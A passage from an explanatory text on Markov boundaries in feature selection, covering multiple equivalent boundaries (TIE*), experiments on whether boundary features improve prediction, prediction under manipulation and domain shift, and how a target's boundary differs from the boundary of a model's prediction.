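In simulations with 1,000 rows, 5% of the variables were hidden and another 5% determined which cases entered the data. With 200 variables, LoCaLS needed fewer than 1,000 independence tests, while most competing methods needed from several thousand to tens of thousands. It was about as accurate as searches of the whole table, or better, and clearly more accurate than local methods that assume there are no hidden causes or no selection bias.

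Li, Zhang and colleagues also applied LoCaLS to 33 genes of the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, measured under 118 conditions. Most of the neighbours it found for a gene belonged to the same chemical pathway as that gene, as biologists would expect. This shows only that the results are plausible, because nobody knows the true causal graph of these genes.

### Copied columns and information equivalence

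Even a complete table can have more than one boundary, as it did when the cough and clinic-visit columns were identical. It also happens if a nurse and a doctor each record whether the patient has a cough and they always agree. The table then has a column C2 that is a copy of C, and both {S, C, A} and {S, C2, A} are boundaries of the disease.

The two cough columns are information equivalent. In general, two sets of features Q and W are information equivalent for Y if each makes the other uninformative:

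P(Y | Q, W) = P(Y | Q) = P(Y | W)

*Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries* is the main study of data with several Markov boundaries, which Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013) argue are common in practice.

Two features can be equivalent without being copies of each other. Suppose that only the presence of a fever matters for a diagnosis, and that two thermometers give slightly different readings but always agree on whether the patient has a fever. Neither reading determines the other, but once one is known, the other adds no information about the diagnosis. More data wouldn't help to choose between them.

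Like the opposite columns in Kohavi and John's example, copies break the link between the boundary and strong relevance. Only smoking and the allergy are strongly relevant here, and keeping just those two would raise the lowest possible squared error among smokers from 0.124 to 0.210. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos (2021), in *Extending greedy feature selection algorithms to multiple solutions*, therefore divide the features differently:

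| Kind of feature | Definition | Disease example with C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Indispensable | in every boundary | S, A |
| Replaceable | in some boundaries but not all | C, C2 |
| Redundant | informative in some context, but in no boundary | G, V |
| Irrelevant | never informative | none |

Two feature sets can predict equally well without being equivalent in this sense. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos give the example of a target that is the sum of two independent features with the same distribution. The two features predict the sum equally well on their own, but the boundary contains both. Equal accuracy is even weaker evidence of equivalence, because the most accurate yes/no rule can ignore a boundary feature.

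### How TIE* finds every boundary

Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues' TIE* runs an ordinary boundary search many times, each time with some columns removed. If the search finds a set that is as informative as the original boundary, that set is another boundary. With the copied column, TIE* would proceed like this:

| Columns removed | Boundary of what remains | As informative as {S, C, A}? |
|---|---|---|
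| none | S, C, A | the original boundary |
| S | G, C, A | no |
| A | S, C | no |
| C | S, C2, A | yes, so it is a second boundary |
| C and C2 | S, V, A | no |

TIE* can stop here. Once removing smoking has failed, removing it along with other columns must fail too, because a smaller table can't contain a boundary that the larger one lacked. The same holds for the allergy and the pair of cough columns.

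The method finds every boundary if the underlying search works on every reduced table and the test of equivalence is always right. There may still be too many boundaries to list. If each of ten boundary features had one copy, there would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, boundaries.

Borboudakis and Tsamardinos propose a faster method for searches that add one feature at a time. It goes back to each step and tries the other features the search could have added. In their main comparison, it needed about half as many independence tests as TIE* and found almost exactly the same sets.

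### How many boundaries the experiments found

In *TIED*, Statnikov and Aliferis (2010) describe a simulated dataset that they built with many Markov boundaries and used in a public challenge to find them all.

The same two researchers tested TIE* on gene data in *Analysis and Computational Dissection of Molecular Signature Multiplicity* (2010). In simulated data with 72 boundaries, TIE* found all 72, with 30 variables and with 1,000. A simpler method, which deletes every feature it selected and then searches again, found only one, because all 72 boundaries have a feature in common. KIAMB, the randomised version of IAMB, found none, because its tests needed more data.

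In simulated data that closely imitated real gene measurements, the number of equally predictive sets fell as the sample grew, but it stayed between 160 and 644 for samples of 4,500 rows or more. Between 53 and 279 of these sets contained no smaller set from the list. Small samples therefore explain only some of the multiplicity.

The tests on real data used six pairs of cancer datasets. Genes were selected and models trained on one dataset of each pair, and the models were then tested on the other, which came from a different laboratory or type of equipment. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. TIE*'s gene sets had the best average AUC, or one statistically indistinguishable from it, in five of the six pairs. Each of the eight competing methods achieved this in at most two. In the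 sixth pair, TIE*'s average AUC was less than 0.009 below the best. The competing methods' AUC was 0.02 to 0.03 lower on the new data than on the original, while TIE*'s hardly changed.

These results show that many different gene lists can predict equally well in new patients. They are weaker evidence that each list is a true boundary, because "best" meant the best of the methods tested, and the underlying search was HITON-PC, which looks for parents and children but not spouses.

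Borboudakis and Tsamardinos found far fewer alternatives in 11 datasets with between 46 and 970 features and between about 2,000 and 60,000 rows. They tuned the search carefully and used strict tests of equivalence. In seven datasets, TIE* found only one set. It found these alternatives in the other four, where R² is the share of the target's variation that a model explains:

| Dataset | Additional sets | Equivalent on new data | Performance |
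|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 2 | 2 | R² from 0.583 to 0.590 |
| Position of CT scans | 19 | 16 | R² of 0.834 for all |
| Indoor location (longitude) | 13 | 10 | R² of 0.938 for all |
| Gina | 1 | 1 | AUC from 0.932 to 0.934 |

Rerunning the six numerical prediction tasks with less training data often produced millions of sets, which made a limit of 1,000 necessary. A long list of boundaries from a small study therefore probably means that the tests couldn't distinguish between the sets.

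### Reporting one boundary or several

Most search methods return only one boundary, and the choice can be arbitrary. Grow-Shrink, for example, would keep whichever cough column came first in the table. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore publish different lists of "relevant" features if their columns were ordered differently. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos consider a single boundary acceptable when the aim is only to predict, but misleading in a medical study that presents one set of risk factors and dismisses the others as superfluous.

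The choice of boundary matters most when readers take the listed variables to be causes. Statnikov and Aliferis construct an example in which gene A causes a disease and gene B is only associated with it, but both genes give the same information about the disease. Either one forms a boundary together with a third gene, C. If a search returned {B, C}, drug developers who read it as a list of causes would target B, which has no effect on the disease.

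One response is to report every boundary. *Select Small Non-Coding RNAs Are Determinants of Survival in Older Adults* does this for molecules in the blood, using TIE* to extract the boundaries. It then estimates each molecule's effect on survival within each boundary and gives the range of the results. Interpreting these effects causally still requires assuming no hidden common causes.

A list of several hundred boundaries is hard to read, but most of them usually share many features. Borboudakis and Tsamardinos therefore draw them as a diagram in which interchangeable features share a box. In the disease example, smoking and allergy would each have a box, and the two cough columns would share one. Statnikov and Aliferis suggest that genes found in more of the boundaries may be closer to the disease's causal pathway, though they warn that this isn't true of every distribution.

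Wang and Wang first test whether the boundary is unique. They take multiple boundaries as a sign of a degenerate causal system, where it may be better to report all the possible causal explanations than to estimate the size of a single effect.

Someone who needs only one set can choose the cheapest. If a nurse's question costs less than a doctor's examination, the hospital can keep the nurse's column without losing accuracy. Before it stops filling in the doctor's column, it should check which of the two its trained model uses.

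Knowledge of the subject can also narrow the possibilities. *Causal graph-based analysis of genome-wide association data in rheumatoid arthritis* applies TIE* to inherited genetic variants. Under standard causal assumptions, each selected variant is a direct cause of the disease, a direct effect, another cause of such an effect, or statistically equivalent to one of these. People inherit their variants before they fall ill, so the disease can't have caused them. But neighbouring variants are often inherited together, which can make them statistically equivalent. Researchers then need laboratory experiments, or data from a population in which the variants occur separately, to find out which one affects the disease.

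## Whether selecting boundary features improves prediction

The full set of features carries the same information about the target as the Markov boundary, so dropping the other features cannot improve predictions based on the true probabilities. Any improvement has to come from learning with limited data, where a learning algorithm can fit chance patterns in the extra features. The size of this effect has to be measured by experiment, and it varies greatly between algorithms.

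### Thirteen real datasets

Aliferis and colleagues compared feature selection methods on 13 real datasets with 86 to 139,351 features and 216 to 15,779 rows. The targets were all yes-or-no and included infant death, personal bankruptcy and whether a molecule binds to the protein thrombin. The main method was HITON-PC, which leaves out spouses. They compared it with 43 alternatives, counting different settings of the same method separately. These included IAMB, Koller and Sahami's algorithm, ranking features by their individual association with the target, recursive feature elimination (which repeatedly trains a classifier and drops the features with the smallest weights), and keeping every feature.

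Each selected set went to two classifiers: a support vector machine, which draws a dividing surface between the two classes, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which goes by the most similar training cases. With the support vector machine, the results were:

| HITON-PC compared with 43 alternatives | Significantly better | No significant difference | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features (fewer is better) | 21 | 16 | 6 |
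| AUC | 9 | 33 | 1 |

The six alternatives that selected fewer features than HITON-PC had an AUC 0.06 to 0.10 lower. The one alternative with a higher AUC was ahead by only 0.018 on average, and it kept more features than HITON-PC, a difference equal to a third of all the columns. HITON-PC typically kept a few percent of the columns.

Keeping every feature was among the 33 alternatives with no significant difference in AUC. On these datasets, selection made the models much smaller but not noticeably more accurate. Smaller models are still useful to a hospital that pays for each measurement. Each comparison covers only the datasets on which both methods finished within two days, which excludes some of the hardest cases for the slower methods.

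In a companion paper, Aliferis and colleagues used simulated networks, where the true boundary is known. Selection did improve accuracy over using all the features in these networks, especially in small samples. With 200 rows, AUC or accuracy was 0.02 to 0.03 higher with the true boundary than with an estimated one, and with 500 rows it was about 0.01 higher. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 rows added 0.01 to 0.04, whether the boundary was true or estimated. Training the classifier to use the features therefore took more data than finding good ones.

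### Accurate models with the wrong features

Researchers often treat the features of an accurate model as clues to causes. To test this practice, Aliferis and colleagues measured how far the selected features were from the target in nine networks, two of which imitated real gene data. On their scale, 0 means every selected feature is a direct cause or effect of the target, and 1 means the features are as far away as randomly chosen ones.

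With 5,000 rows, HITON-PC scored 0.20, or 0.04 if it first discarded features whose association with the target could easily be due to chance. Rankings by individual association scored about 0.44, and recursive feature elimination scored about 0.57. The elastic net, a linear method that sets many weights to zero, scored between 0.73 and 0.78. Yet several of these methods predicted about as well as HITON-PC. In one network with 270 variables, HITON-PC found all five of a target's direct causes and effects, plus one false positive nearby. Recursive feature elimination found four of the five, along with many features scattered across the network.

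Features far from the target can predict it well because many variables in a densely connected network carry overlapping information, and modern classifiers can handle redundant features. Aliferis and colleagues conclude that good classification is "greatly misleading" as evidence for a causal hypothesis.

The same caution applies to HITON-PC's output. The target in the simulated lung cancer network has 26 parents and children. With 100 rows, Aliferis and colleagues found that HITON-PC missed about 18 of them under most settings, but a classifier trained on its selection still had an AUC of 0.99. Adding 7,990 irrelevant columns lowered the AUC only to 0.98. The selected genes would make an excellent diagnostic test, but they would give a drug developer less than a third of the target's direct causes and effects.

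### 3,450 simulated tables

Wan and colleagues built SCM3K, a benchmark of 3,450 regression tasks (the target is a number), to measure how much knowing the boundary helps current models predict. Each task has 1,000 rows and between 40 and 1,000 features, and its data come from a random network with known arrows. The relationships are linear in some tasks and nonlinear in others, and the type of noise also varies.

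They trained six kinds of model twice on every task, once on all the features and once on the true boundary, and compared the root mean squared error on new cases:

| Model | How it treats extra columns | Median reduction in error with the true boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | shrinks the weights but doesn't set them to zero | 35% |
| Neural network | has no built-in selection | 24% |
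| TabICL | reads every column | 18% |
| TabPFN | reads every column | 12% |
| XGBoost | chooses which columns its decision trees use | 4% |
| LASSO | sets many weights to exactly zero | 2% |

TabPFN and TabICL are transformers pretrained on millions of synthetic prediction tasks, and they make predictions on a new table without further training. Despite this pretraining, removing useless columns still clearly improved their predictions. XGBoost and LASSO gained little because they already do much of the selection themselves.

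The boundary helped most in wide tables where few of the columns belonged to it, and the gains were small below 200 features. Width isn't the only possible explanation, because the wide tables in SCM3K usually also have a larger share of redundant columns. Tables with up to 100 features came from dense networks, with 20% or 40% of the possible arrows, while wider ones came from networks with 1% to 4%. Taken alone, the share of redundant columns and the choice of model each explain about 22% of the variation in the relative gain, the number of features explains 17%, and the type of relationship explains only 1%.

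### The cost of a useless column

Linear regression shows where the extra error comes from. Suppose Y is a weighted sum of the boundary features plus noise with variance σ². We fit the weights by least squares to n rows, using p columns that include the whole boundary. Any extra columns have a true weight of zero, but their estimated weights will usually differ slightly from zero because the data are noisy.

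Write β for the true weights and β̂ for the estimated ones. The error for a new case x is

Y − x·β̂ = noise − x·(β̂ − β)

The noise in the new case is independent of the errors in the weights, so the two parts contribute separately to the expected squared error. The noise contributes σ², which no model can avoid. For the second part, let D be the training table and Σ the covariance matrix of the features. The covariance matrix of the estimated weights is σ²(DᵀD)⁻¹, so the expected squared error from the weights is

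σ² × tr(Σ × E[(DᵀD)⁻¹])

If the features are normally distributed with mean zero, E[(DᵀD)⁻¹] equals Σ⁻¹ ÷ (n − p − 1). The two covariance matrices cancel and leave the identity matrix, whose diagonal sums to p. The total is therefore

expected squared error = σ² + σ²p ÷ (n − p − 1)

Wan and colleagues use this formula. With F columns and k boundary members, using the full table instead of the boundary alone increases prediction error by the difference between the formula's values at p = F and p = k. When F is small compared with n, this is roughly σ²(F − k) ÷ n, so each useless column adds about σ² ÷ n.

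The exact formula gives these errors for a target with 20 boundary features and a noise variance of 1:

| Columns used | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (the boundary) | 1.02 | 1.002 |
| 200 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 800 | 5.02 | 1.09 |

With 800 columns and 1,000 rows, the error is almost five times as large as with the boundary features alone. The rough formula gives a difference of only 0.78, because it becomes inaccurate as the number of columns approaches the number of rows. With ten times as many rows, most of the extra error disappears.

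The formula is exact only for least squares with normally distributed features. Ridge regression, trees and neural networks limit the influence of useless features in different ways, so the benefit of selecting boundary features has to be measured separately for each.

### The cost of a missing feature

Leaving out a boundary feature causes a different kind of error. Suppose the omitted feature has weight β, and v is the variance that remains in it after the best prediction from the kept features. The lowest possible squared error then rises by β²v. This increase doesn't depend on the number of rows, so collecting more data doesn't reduce it. If the kept features nearly determine the missing one, v is close to zero and the omission barely increases the error.

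In the disease example, leaving out the allergy raises the lowest possible squared error among smokers from 0.124 to 0.136. By the variance formula, each useless column adds about 0.124 ÷ n to the error, where n is the number of rows. This is only a rough estimate because the disease isn't a linear function of its boundary. With 1,000 rows, omitting the allergy raises the error about as much as adding 100 useless columns would, and with 10,000 rows, about as much as adding 1,000.

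When the dataset is small, dropping a feature that belongs to the boundary can still improve prediction. In the linear case, this happens when β²v is smaller than about σ² ÷ n, because estimating the feature's weight then adds more error than including the feature removes. The best set of features for prediction from 100 rows may therefore be smaller than the boundary.

Wan and colleagues compared the two kinds of mistake by removing members from the true boundary or adding other features to it. Per feature, removal harmed prediction more than addition in every case they reported. The difference was large for LASSO, which is barely affected by extra features. For ridge regression, it narrowed as the datasets grew to include more features. Standard measures of search accuracy, such as the F1 score, weight the two mistakes equally, so the search method with the best score may not lead to the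 best predictions.

### Training on an estimated boundary

Outside a simulation, nobody can hand the model its true boundary. Wan and colleagues therefore estimated it with Grow-Shrink, HITON-MB and GES, a score-based search for the whole network. The last three columns of this table give the percentage of tasks in which a model trained on the estimate beat the same model trained on all the features:

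| Features | Method | Boundary members found | Selections that were correct | Ridge | TabPFN | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Grow-Shrink | 69% | 84% | 48.6 | 20.7 | 48.6 |
| 40 | HITON-MB | 43% | 76% | 10.5 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| 40 | GES | 33% | 83% | 6.7 | 1.1 | 13.6 |
| 100 | Grow-Shrink | 61% | 71% | 35.4 | 39.1 | 43.8 |
| 100 | HITON-MB | 18% | 58% | 1.7 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 200 | Grow-Shrink | 75% | 57% | 98.9 | 37.4 | 77.9 |
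| 200 | HITON-MB | 49% | 82% | 58.0 | 1.1 | 55.8 |

The paper concludes that selecting the features in an estimated boundary rarely improves prediction over using the full table. That is a fair summary for TabPFN, and for most combinations with 100 features or fewer. But it understates the benefit for ridge regression and XGBoost at 200 features, where both usually predicted better with the features selected by either method than with the full table.

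At 200 features, missing boundary features also hurt prediction more than including useless ones. A larger share of the features HITON-MB selected belonged to the boundary, but it missed half of the boundary. Grow-Shrink found three quarters of the boundary and included many useless features, yet its selections beat the full table far more often with every model. For TabPFN, a model fitted to the artificial errors predicts that a selection must contain more than about 80% of the boundary to beat the full table. None of the three methods averaged that much at any table size.

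Running time was the other obstacle. Within the computing budget, GES finished only 9.4% of the tasks with 80 features and none with 100, and the other two methods finished none with more than about 200. So none of the three methods produced results for the wide tables where the true boundary helps most.

HITON-PC missed most of the target's neighbours in the lung cancer network with hardly any loss of accuracy, while similar omissions in SCM3K reduced accuracy considerably. The difference probably comes from v, the part of a missing feature that the others can't predict. Genes in the same process tend to rise and fall together, so one can replace another. In SCM3K, every variable has its own independent noise, so the other columns can't fully replace it.

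These results favour including doubtful features when choosing a feature set. Wan and colleagues tested larger sets, made of the boundary plus the boundaries of its members, and found that they predicted less well than the exact boundary but better than the full table. They also propose training models like TabPFN to estimate the boundary and make predictions together, with a heavier penalty for missing a member than for adding a useless feature. This is possible with synthetic training tables because their true boundaries are known, but the proposal has not yet been tested.

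### How much spouses matter

Searching for parents and children alone is easier than searching for the whole boundary, but leaving out the spouses can worsen predictions. In SCM3K, omitting them reduced TabPFN's performance by 10.8 to 20.9 percentage points in tables with 200 to 800 features, and ridge regression's by 9.9 to 17.0 points across all table sizes. But in the simulations by Aliferis and colleagues, the full boundary's advantage over the true parents and children was never more than 0.02 in AUC, and with 200 rows it wasn't statistically significant.

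A spouse is useful when it accounts for much of the variation in the shared child. Suppose we roll two dice and want to guess the first from the total. A total of 7 leaves all six numbers equally likely for the first die. If we also see the second die, we can subtract it from the total and know the first exactly. The allergy in the disease example is less useful, because only one person in five has it and coughs have other causes.

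The two sets of experiments also differ in the task. AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases, so a spouse can make the estimates more precise without changing the AUC much. SCM3K's networks are also random, whereas most of the networks in the other study were designed to represent real systems or derived from real data. A target may have more influential spouses in random networks than in real ones. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their results need confirmation on real data, that they didn't tune the models separately for each dataset, and that results may differ for classification.

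### When an effect of the target is manipulated

In all of these experiments, the new cases came from the same process as the training data. In use, a model may receive cases from a different process, and the results don't show which changes in the process would leave its predictions accurate.

The probability of the target Y given its boundary depends only on the probability tables that contain Y, which in the disease example are those for the disease and the cough. A model trained on the old records therefore still gives the right probability for every patient if fewer people smoke or more people develop allergies, but not if something changes how coughs arise.

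Suppose a new medicine stops half of all coughs, whatever their cause. Before the medicine, a smoker with no allergy and no cough had an 8.7% chance of disease. The chance is now 21.3%, because many sick people have stopped coughing, but the model still outputs 8.7%. Its output remains correct for smokers who still cough, since the medicine removed the same share of coughs among the sick and the healthy.

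The medicine doesn't affect a model that uses only smoking, but that model was much less accurate to begin with. Its squared error among smokers is 0.210, compared with 0.124 for the boundary model before the change. The boundary model's error rises steadily as the medicine stops more coughs. It passes 0.210 only when about 64% of coughs have disappeared, and would reach 0.259 if all of them did. A model that relies on an effect of the target can therefore remain more accurate through a fairly large change.

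Effects of the target cause another problem when the prediction must be made before they occur. A doctor who wants to know which healthy patients will develop the disease next year can't use a cough that the disease hasn't caused yet. Old records contain the cough because staff filled in that column later. A search of those records would select it, and it would predict well in a test on other old records, but the model would be useless for next year's patients. The problem can be avoided by removing any column that won't be available at the time of prediction before searching for the boundary. Without the cough and the clinic visit, the boundary is smoking alone.

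### The 2008 Causation and Prediction Challenge

A public competition in 2008 asked participants to make predictions after this kind of change. *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) describes its four tasks, each with a yes-or-no target. The training data and one test set came from the same undisturbed system. In two other test sets, an outside agent had manipulated some of the variables. Participants submitted their predictions and a list of the features they had used.

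*LUCAS and LUCAP* describes the toy example that accompanied the challenge. In its extreme case, which is rarely possible in real experiments, the experimenter sets every variable except the target. The target then no longer influences its former effects, so only its direct causes still predict it, and they form its new boundary.

The boundary is still the right set to look for after a manipulation, as long as it is the target's boundary in the manipulated system. *A Strategy for Making Predictions Under Manipulation* (Brown and Tsamardinos, 2008) describes a method that learns the network and the direction of its arrows, checks which arrows could be due to hidden common causes, and then selects that boundary. This requires much more than an ordinary boundary search, which doesn't need to separate causes from effects.

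### Causal features in new places and populations

Using only a target's causes might be safer when its effects can become unreliable predictors. If the mechanism producing the target stays the same while everything else may change, a model based on all the target's direct causes has the smallest worst-case error over arbitrary interventions on the features.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has several domains, such as different groups of people, so that a model can be trained in some and tested in another. From published research and expert advice, they compiled a strict list of features that almost certainly affect the target, and a broader list of features that plausibly do. In five tasks they also identified features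 that the target almost certainly affects. Some examples:

| Task | All features | Plausible causes | Almost certain causes | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 | none listed |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none listed |

For diabetes, the strict list contains education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is on only the broader list, because treatment with insulin can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure and heart disease count as effects of diabetes.

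In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the best accuracy, within the margin of error, both in the original domains and in the new one. The broader list came next and the strict list last. In seven tasks, models with the strict list did little more than always output the most common answer. Causal features also did not make accuracy more stable. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less from the original domains to the new one with all the features. The strict list had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where the model always output the most common answer.

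Nastl and Hardt checked whether their lists had misled them by removing or adding single features and by trying 500 random subsets of the columns in each task. The only exceptions came from a task about predicting whether students answer a question correctly. In that task, removing the column for the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain, although that skill is clearly a cause of the result. Training methods meant to find stable causal relationships didn't beat the broader list in any of the eight tasks where they could be used.

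None of these feature sets was an estimated Markov boundary, so the study doesn't test boundary selection directly. The strict list leaves out effects and spouses, so it would generally fall short of a blanket even if the causes were known perfectly. The theory predicts its lower accuracy in the original domains. More surprisingly, adding effects to the causes, which brings the set closer to a boundary, improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks where effects could be added. Effects alone did no better than a constant answer in the original domains, and in two tasks they did extremely poorly in the new one.

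As one explanation, Nastl and Hardt suggest that the domains may contain the same kinds of people in different proportions. If each kind has the same probabilities of the target in every domain, the best model in one domain is also the best in the others. They also point out that causal effects vary from place to place. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

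### Which relationships stayed the same

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*. They examined three of the tasks in which causal features did worst, and found that many of the features labelled as causes were those whose relationship with the target changed most between domains. In the income task, these included place of birth and race. Many of the other features had nearly the same relationship with the target in every domain. If a cause's mechanism stays fixed across domains, either the labels were wrong or unrecorded variables were interfering. On this reading, the assumptions behind causal prediction failed in these experiments, so the results don't show whether it works when those assumptions hold.

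Nastl and Hardt largely agree about the assumptions, saying that their results don't contradict the theory and that its conditions are unlikely to hold in tables like these. The remaining disagreement is over how much that matters. Someone choosing features for a real table usually can't verify that every cause is recorded and every mechanism is stable, so the failure of those assumptions in ordinary data is a practical objection to using causes alone.

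Machlanski and colleagues also give a simulation in which the causal model wins. The target is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal feature, r stands for several features labelled non-causal, and s is 1 in the training data. If s is still 1 in the test data, a model with all the features does better. If s is −1, so that the relationship with r has reversed, the model with x alone does better.

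The model with only x can predict better even without a complete reversal. Suppose r is unrelated to x, and let q be the variance that b·r contributes to the target in training. Beyond the noise, the expected squared error in the test data is (1 − s)²q for the model with all the features and s²q for the model with only x, so the model with only x has the lower error when s is below one half. But the simulation computes y from r as well as from x, so r is a cause of y despite being labelled non-causal. The outcome depends on which relationship changed, and the same calculation would favour dropping x if a had changed instead.

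This makes the choice of test data important. In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) look for benchmarks in which misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. When they reverse, a model's accuracy in the old domain is a poor guide to its accuracy in the new one. If the models that do best on old data also do best on new data, the benchmark probably contains no such reversal and gives causal features little chance to show an advantage.

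## Why the target's boundary need not explain a model's prediction

A hospital sometimes wants to know why a model output "disease" for a particular patient, and the Markov boundary seems like a natural answer. *Directed acyclic graphs and causal thinking in clinical risk prediction modeling* suggests using Markov blankets to choose a clinical model's predictors, partly because doctors are reluctant to use models they can't interpret. Tan and Liu (2013), in *Feature selection and prediction with a Markov blanket structure learning algorithm*, object that neural networks and support vector machines offer little insight into their predictions, and propose a classifier that uses only the target's blanket.

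In both cases, the researcher finds the blanket first and builds the model from it. It is tempting to reason the same way about a model that somebody has already trained on the full table:

1. The boundary of Y carries all the information that the features hold about Y.
2. The model predicts Y well.
3. The model's output is therefore due to the boundary features.

The first statement is true by definition, and the second is true of any good model. But the conclusion is about Ŷ, and neither premise is about which inputs the model uses. A model relies on a feature when changing that input alone can change its output. The boundary of Y depends only on the data-generating process and the recorded columns, so training a model does not change it.

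Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, study recourse, which means telling people what they could change to get a different decision. They state the missing premise explicitly by assuming an "aligned model", one trained only on the boundary features. They then prove that these features determine the model's output and that no other feature can change it. Both proofs depend on the assumption, because a feature can't affect the output of a model that never receives it.

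### Models that rely on features outside the boundary

A model fitted by least squares uses practically every redundant column it receives. Noise in the training data gives such a column a small estimated weight, and if the noise is continuous, the probability that this weight is exactly zero is zero. Changing the column therefore slightly changes the model's output.

Many slight effects can add up. In the earlier example with 1,000 rows, adding 780 useless columns to the 20 boundary features made the error almost five times as large. Nearly all of the extra error came from the model's reliance on the useless columns.

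Other learners come to rely on redundant columns in different ways. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, consider a collection of randomised decision trees trained on two identical columns. Some trees split on one column and some on the other, so the collection can rely on both, although either is uninformative once the other is known.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu's experiments suggest that this matters in practice. They trained a neural network and XGBoost on seven public datasets about credit, income and hospital readmission. They compared methods that collect a person's features one at a time by counting how many changes to the record each method found that would flip the model's output. Methods that could collect any feature found more such changes than a method confined to the estimated boundary, which Galwaduge and Samarabandu attribute to features outside the boundary.

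They describe features inside the boundary as more "decision-relevant". That may be true of the real outcome, but a feature that can flip the model's output is relevant to the model's decision, whether or not it belongs to the boundary. The boundaries in these experiments were also estimates, so some of the features left outside may have been true members.

### Models that ignore boundary features

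A model can also leave some members of the boundary unused. The doctor with a cut-off of 0.45 treats everyone who has a cough and no allergy. A classifier that follows this rule does not use smoking, although smoking is in the boundary and triples the risk of disease.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu's theorem guarantees that a boundary feature can flip the output, provided its effect on the probabilities is large enough to change which answer is most probable. One of their datasets, used to predict whether a borrower would get into financial difficulty within two years, seems to show a case where the effect is too small. The estimated boundary contained 3 of the 10 features. Their method, which used only those three, found almost no changes that flipped the output, while methods that used more features found some.

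Training can leave features out too. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. If a simple pattern is usually right, the network may never learn a more complicated one. In Wang and Wang's simulation, for example, two features outside the boundary match the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂ 95% of the time. A network could predict fairly well by copying one of them and never learn to combine X₁ and X₂.

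A pattern that works in the training data for the wrong reason is called a shortcut. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, cite a study in which violet highlighting on an image significantly affected whether a commercial skin cancer detection network classified the lesion as cancerous. The researchers could establish this because they had the same images with and without the highlighting.

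### Equally accurate models with different features

How much does a model's accuracy reveal about the features it relies on? Suppose that half of all patients smoke, and that 95% of people with a cough go to the clinic, compared with 1% of people without one. The table gives the accuracy of five simple rules:

| The rule outputs "disease" for | Features it relies on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| smokers with a cough and no allergy | S, C, A | 86.8% |
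| everyone with a cough and no allergy | C, A | 86.4% |
| smokers who went to the clinic and have no allergy | S, V, A | 86.2% |
| smokers with a cough | S, C | 85.5% |
| nobody | none | 80.0% |

The first rule has the highest possible accuracy and uses exactly the features in the boundary. The second omits one of these features, and the third replaces one with a feature outside the boundary, yet both are almost as accurate as the first.

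The first two rules give different predictions for only 68 patients in 1,000, the non-smokers with a cough and no allergy. On average, 36 of these patients are healthy and 32 have the disease, so the first rule is right about four more patients than the second. In a test on 1,000 patients, the second rule could easily score higher by chance.

### The boundary of the prediction

To explain a model's prediction Ŷ, it is more useful to find the features that form the boundary of Ŷ than those that form the boundary of the target. If the model adds no randomness of its own, then Ŷ = f(X), and the inputs the model relies on determine Ŷ. These inputs always form a Markov blanket of Ŷ, because the other features add no information about Ŷ once these inputs are known.

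If every combination of feature values can occur, these inputs are also the only boundary of Ŷ. When a model relies on a feature, some two records differ only in that feature and get different outputs. Both records can occur, so the other features do not always determine the output. The feature is therefore informative about Ŷ given all the others, and every blanket must include it.

Raskutti and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous features and outputs that vary smoothly, such as risk scores. Its two main conditions are that the features determine the outcome exactly and that no feature is determined by the others. Real outcomes such as diseases rarely meet the first condition, but a trained model's output does, because the model computes it from the features.

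For the rule with a cut-off of 0.45, the boundary of Ŷ is {C, A}, while the boundary of Y is {S, C, A}. The two boundaries can also share no members. For example, if a model outputs "disease" for patients who have seen cigarette advertising and visited the clinic, the boundary of its prediction is {G, V}.

Any search method for the boundary of Y can look for the boundary of Ŷ instead if one replaces the column of diagnoses with the model's outputs. The search still has to condition on other features. The 0.45 rule outputs "disease" for 24.8% of smokers and 13.6% of non-smokers, because smokers cough more. Smoking is therefore associated with Ŷ, but it adds no information about Ŷ once the cough and the allergy are known.

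The match between reliance and the boundary of Ŷ also requires the table to contain the model's actual inputs. The table often lacks them when the model classifies images, because the inputs are pixels and people want an explanation in terms of visible objects. Sani and colleagues simulated 5,000 images containing vertical bars, horizontal bars, circles and rectangles. The target depended only on vertical bars and circles, but rectangles were more common in images with circles or horizontal bars. They trained a neural network on the pixels, and it classified 81% of new images correctly.

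They then left circles out of the list of features and searched for a graph of the other three shapes and the network's output, using a method that allows for hidden common causes. The resulting graph correctly showed vertical bars as a possible cause of the output. It also showed that rectangles were associated with the output only through an unrecorded variable, which was the circles.

If the network had learned the true pattern, all three recorded shapes would belong to the boundary of Ŷ. A rectangle is evidence of a circle, but weaker evidence when there is also a horizontal bar, which could explain the rectangle instead. But adding a rectangle or a horizontal bar to an image wouldn't change the network's output. The boundary of a prediction can therefore include features that the model doesn't rely on, just as hidden common causes can put yellow fingers in the boundary of a disease.

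### Finding out which copy a model uses

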